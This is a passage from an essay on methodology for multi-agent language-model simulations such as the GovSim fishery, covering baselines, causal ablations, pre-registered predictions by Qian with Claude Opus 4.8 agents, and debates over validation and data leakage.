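The computed policy does no better than the one-line rule "take a tenth of the fish", which gives five agents exactly the sustainable harvest. Surviving twelve months therefore doesn't show that a model planned ahead. Reaching the maximum of 120 tonnes per agent is a harder test. DeepSeek-V3's agents nearly reached it, with 119.4 tonnes each, while GPT-4o's agents, which also survived every fishery run in 2024, caught only 71 tonnes each.

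The programs rewarded for their own catch emptied the lake in the first month despite all that practice, so rapid collapse can occur without any misreading of the instructions. The language models may have failed for a different reason. Llama-2-70B's agents also lasted one month and caught 20 tonnes each, but they had asked for exactly 20, an equal share of the fish, while the programs had asked for about 48 each. Survival time and catch were the same in both cases, so the difference is visible only in the requests.

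When the reward was the group's average catch, the five programs no longer ruined the lake, but in one version they survived by hardly fishing at all. A survival rate of 100 percent would not have shown that the fishery was useless. The programs probably fished so little because of how they practised. Half of each program's choices were random, and a random request averaged 21.25 tonnes, so the random half alone came to more than 10 tonnes per agent a month, which was already too much for the lake. A program could protect the group's future catch only by asking for almost nothing in the other half.

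When the programs chose less randomly, the group caught nearly as much as possible, although the catch was divided unequally. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues put 200 such programs at a proportionally larger lake, the fishery collapsed in the first month, so a common interest doesn't ensure that a large group can coordinate.

Kant-Q, the researchers' own method, has each agent learn which catch would be best if every agent took it. It applies the idea behind GovSim's universalization prompt without using language. An agent updates its table only after a month in which all agents requested the same catch. When the agents share one sequence of random choices during practice, this happens every month, and they learn the best policy. With separate random choices it hardly ever happens, and the lake lasted less than half a year. The good result therefore shows what copies of one system can do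 if someone has coordinated them in advance. Bharadwaj and colleagues also acknowledge that a Kant-Q agent doesn't detect or punish cheating.

An agent that does nothing can serve as a baseline. In the first vending-machine test, such an agent would have stayed solvent for longer than any recorded run lasted.

### Finding the cause

A baseline can show that survival was possible, but not why a particular group failed. To find out why, researchers can repeat the run with the same model and seeds, make one change that targets the suspected cause, and see whether the group still collapses.

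| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood rules | Before each choice, show next month's stock for several possible total catches | The agents stop overusing the resource |
| Failed tools | Replace the model with a script that sends correct actions through the same tools | The script fails too |
| Overspending | Cap the agent's spending at the level of an agent that survived | The agent survives with the same chances to earn |
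| Conflict of interest | Pay every agent the group's average | The agents stop overusing the resource |
| Rational panic | Guarantee the payoff from waiting, whatever the others do | The agents wait |

The forecast in the first row doesn't name the safe catch, unlike the sentence that Piatti and colleagues added to GovSim. The forecast would be a good test for Llama-3-70B, which could calculate the fishery's safe limit but correctly predicted next month's fish only 16 percent of the time. If its agents still took too much after seeing the forecast, a failure to foresee the consequences couldn't be the main cause.

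Agents can also misunderstand a situation because the instructions are wrong. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, found such an error in an early round of experiments with Claude Opus 4.8. One prompt contained a statement that the agent did not see a certain signal, followed by the signal itself.

The same round had a failure of the second kind, in a betting market where the program could read only 36 percent of the agents' replies. Many agents reasoned until they reached the length limit and never stated a bet. The program filled the gaps with equal bets on every outcome, and these substitute bets determined who became rich. After Qian changed the reply format and raised the limit, the program could read every reply. If the unreadable replies had gone unnoticed, the market's results would have looked like evidence about Claude's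 judgment.

In the Energy Society, we can roughly estimate in advance what a limit on overspending would do. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens a day, while the surviving Gemma4-E4B wrote 4,200. If the researchers had capped Qwen3.5-9B at 4,200, it would have spent about 189 units of energy a day and earned 171, assuming its earnings held up. The daily loss of 18 units adds up to 540 over the run, well below its likely starting balance of at least 1,500. If it still ran out of energy under the cap, the problem would be its earnings, because the shorter reasoning must have led to fewer correct answers.

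Bharadwaj and colleagues in effect tested their own programs for conflict. When they rewarded each of five agents with the group's average, the agents survived for twelve months instead of collapsing in month one, so conflicting interests caused that collapse. For a language model, the corresponding change is to tell each agent that it receives a fifth of the total catch. The result may not be the same. If Llama-2-70B's agents still asked for an equal share of all the fish, conflict couldn't explain their collapse.

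The guarantee in the last row works like deposit insurance. In the bank that Fu and colleagues simulated, it would promise 1.114 units to everyone who stays, even if the bank fails. A depositor who feared only that others would withdraw would then have no reason to leave. Anyone who still withdrew would have misread the offer or be acting out of general caution. The European Central Bank's working paper includes a similar test, in which an agent faces no other active investors.

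Two problems can also cause a collapse together. If an agent spends too much and has trouble with the tool for earning more, fixing either problem may save it, and both tests will then come out positive. Researchers need another run with both fixes to see whether they help more together than either does alone.

### Predictions written down in advance

An explanation researchers find after a collapse may fit only that collapse. It is more convincing if they use it to predict the next result. In July 2026, Qian reported such a test on small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. He published his predictions, pass marks and judging rules before the runs they applied to. The experiment cost $138.76. The table lists the main predictions.

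| Prediction | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in the growth of wealth equal differences in information | Within 0.05 | Passed (at most 0.046 off) |
| Two clues that are useless alone are valuable together | Gain of at least 0.347 | Passed (0.621) |
| Better-informed agents end up richer | 4 of 5 runs | Passed (4 of 5) |
| Agents with identical information end up equally rich | Within 10% in 4 of 5 runs | Failed (2 of 4 usable runs) |
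| A population's distance from its target follows a smooth formula | At least 6 of 9 conditions usable | No answer (none usable) |

The first four predictions concern betting on the result of three coin flips, which has eight possible outcomes. All bets go into a pool, and those who bet on the right outcome share it. An agent that sees one coin can rule out half of the outcomes and double its bets on the rest, which is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in Qian's units of information. An agent that sees two coins can quadruple its bets on the remaining outcomes, worth 1.39. If $G$ is the average growth of an agent's wealth per round, on a logarithmic scale, and $I$ is its information, the prediction for any two agents is

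$$G_a - G_b = I_a - I_b.$$

The two sides of the equation agreed closely, but Qian notes that they match automatically if agents report exactly the right probabilities. He also calculated both sides from the same reports, so the result mainly shows that Claude worked out the probabilities well.

The failed prediction, that two agents with the same information would end up with the same wealth, is more relevant to collapse. Agents often bet everything on one outcome, so if their bets differed in a single round, the one that was wrong lost all its money and could never bet again. This could happen even between two copies of one model with equal knowledge, so an agent's ruin in such a market doesn't show that it was less able than the survivor. Qian suggests testing this explanation by limiting the size of bets or guaranteeing a minimum wealth.

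In the last experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One reward, of strength $g$, grew toward a peak of $12g$ at position 12. A separate bonus, $\gamma$, was available only at position 0, the target. Qian predicted that the group's average distance from the target would be proportional to

$$\frac{Vg}{\gamma},$$

where $V$ measures how widely the agents are spread out. The formula applies only while they stay spread out, and Qian had required a $V$ of at least 5.31. In 72 runs it never exceeded 4.85, and in most it was close to zero, because the agents gathered in one place. Qian calls this a collapse of dispersion, which has nothing to do with ruin. By the rules he had set, the experiment could not answer the question, so he reports the formula as neither confirmed nor refuted.

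He concludes that incentives either switch such a population from one outcome to another or have no effect. This is less surprising given that a simple rule, which compares $12g$ with $\gamma$ and sends everyone to whichever of the two places has the higher payoff, predicts where the groups usually ended up in all nine conditions. A game with a single, gradually shifting peak might have produced a smoother response.

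The exceptions to the rule are another reason to make more than one run. With $g = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 6$, seven groups settled near the higher reward and one settled almost exactly on the target, so a researcher who made only one run would have had a one-in-eight chance of reporting the opposite of the usual result.

The same approach would suit the fishery. If GPT-4o-mini empties the lake because it divides the whole stock equally among the group, it should request 25 tonnes in a group of four. In a group of five, it should still request 20 tonnes if the remaining fish triple each month, although the safe catch would rise to about 13 tonnes per agent. Researchers could write down both predictions before running the simulation.

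### Evidence about people, or about agents?

Researchers also use some of these simulations to support claims about human behaviour, which need a different kind of evidence. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025; first circulated in April 2025 as *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*) reviewed 35 studies that use language models to imitate human social life. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether readers, or even another language model, rated the agents' behaviour as believable.

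Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard under which researchers should check the mechanism or outcome that the simulation is meant to explain, compare it with human data or a benchmark fixed in advance, and report several runs. They argue that language models make this harder than older rule-based simulations did, because nobody can fully trace why a model gives an answer and because models often reproduce stereotypes. Borah's comparison of GPT-4o's kings with human ones does not meet the standard, because the humans played only one round.

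Training text is another problem. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that a group of agents may seem to develop behaviour spontaneously when the models are only repeating results in that text. They were criticising an experiment in which randomly paired agents earn a reward if they choose the same word, and the whole population eventually settles on one.

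Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defends their experiment and reports that, when asked about the game, every model assumed it had a single partner, so none recognized the population experiment. Small groups of agents that kept using a different word could also overturn the established one, which wouldn't happen if the models were following a fixed script.

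This defence works well for the word game, where no word is better than another and the training text can't contain the answer, but it works less well for the fishery, which has a correct answer. A model trained on text about GovSim may reproduce the safe catch, and one trained on Hardin's work may predict a tragedy of the commons.

A simulation can test agents without modelling people, which is the best reply to the wider critique. Larooij and Törnberg themselves left out studies that didn't aim to reproduce human behaviour. A company that plans to let five copies of a model share a computing budget needs to know what those copies will do, whether or not five villagers would do the same.

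In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) develop this reply into a research programme. They argue that societies of agents deserve study in their own right, and they define such a society as one whose members pursue their own objectives, live under common rules, decide for themselves, and interact in large numbers over a long time. In their view, no existing system fully has all four properties. GovSim's five agents are probably too few, and the hundreds of strategies that Willis and colleagues tested run as fixed code, so they don't decide anything during the game.

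The number of agents matters for some questions, such as how a rumour spreads, but a collapse doesn't require many. Four were enough to drain the electricity reserve. Lee and colleagues also warn that causes become harder to identify as a simulated society becomes more complex, and they want researchers to make each property an adjustable setting. For example, Emergence World has more than 120 tools, three kinds of crime and a constitution, and it is still unclear why its Grok agents didn't recharge.

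A simulation meant to test agents rather than model people has to resemble the agents' actual work. The company with the computing budget should therefore compare its simulation with records of its own agents at work, using their actual instructions and tools. GovSim's lake would be a poor substitute if an administrator can add credits whenever they run out, because the budget would then have no permanent collapse like the lake's. In that case, the company would learn more from counting how often the administrator had to step in than from a survival rate.
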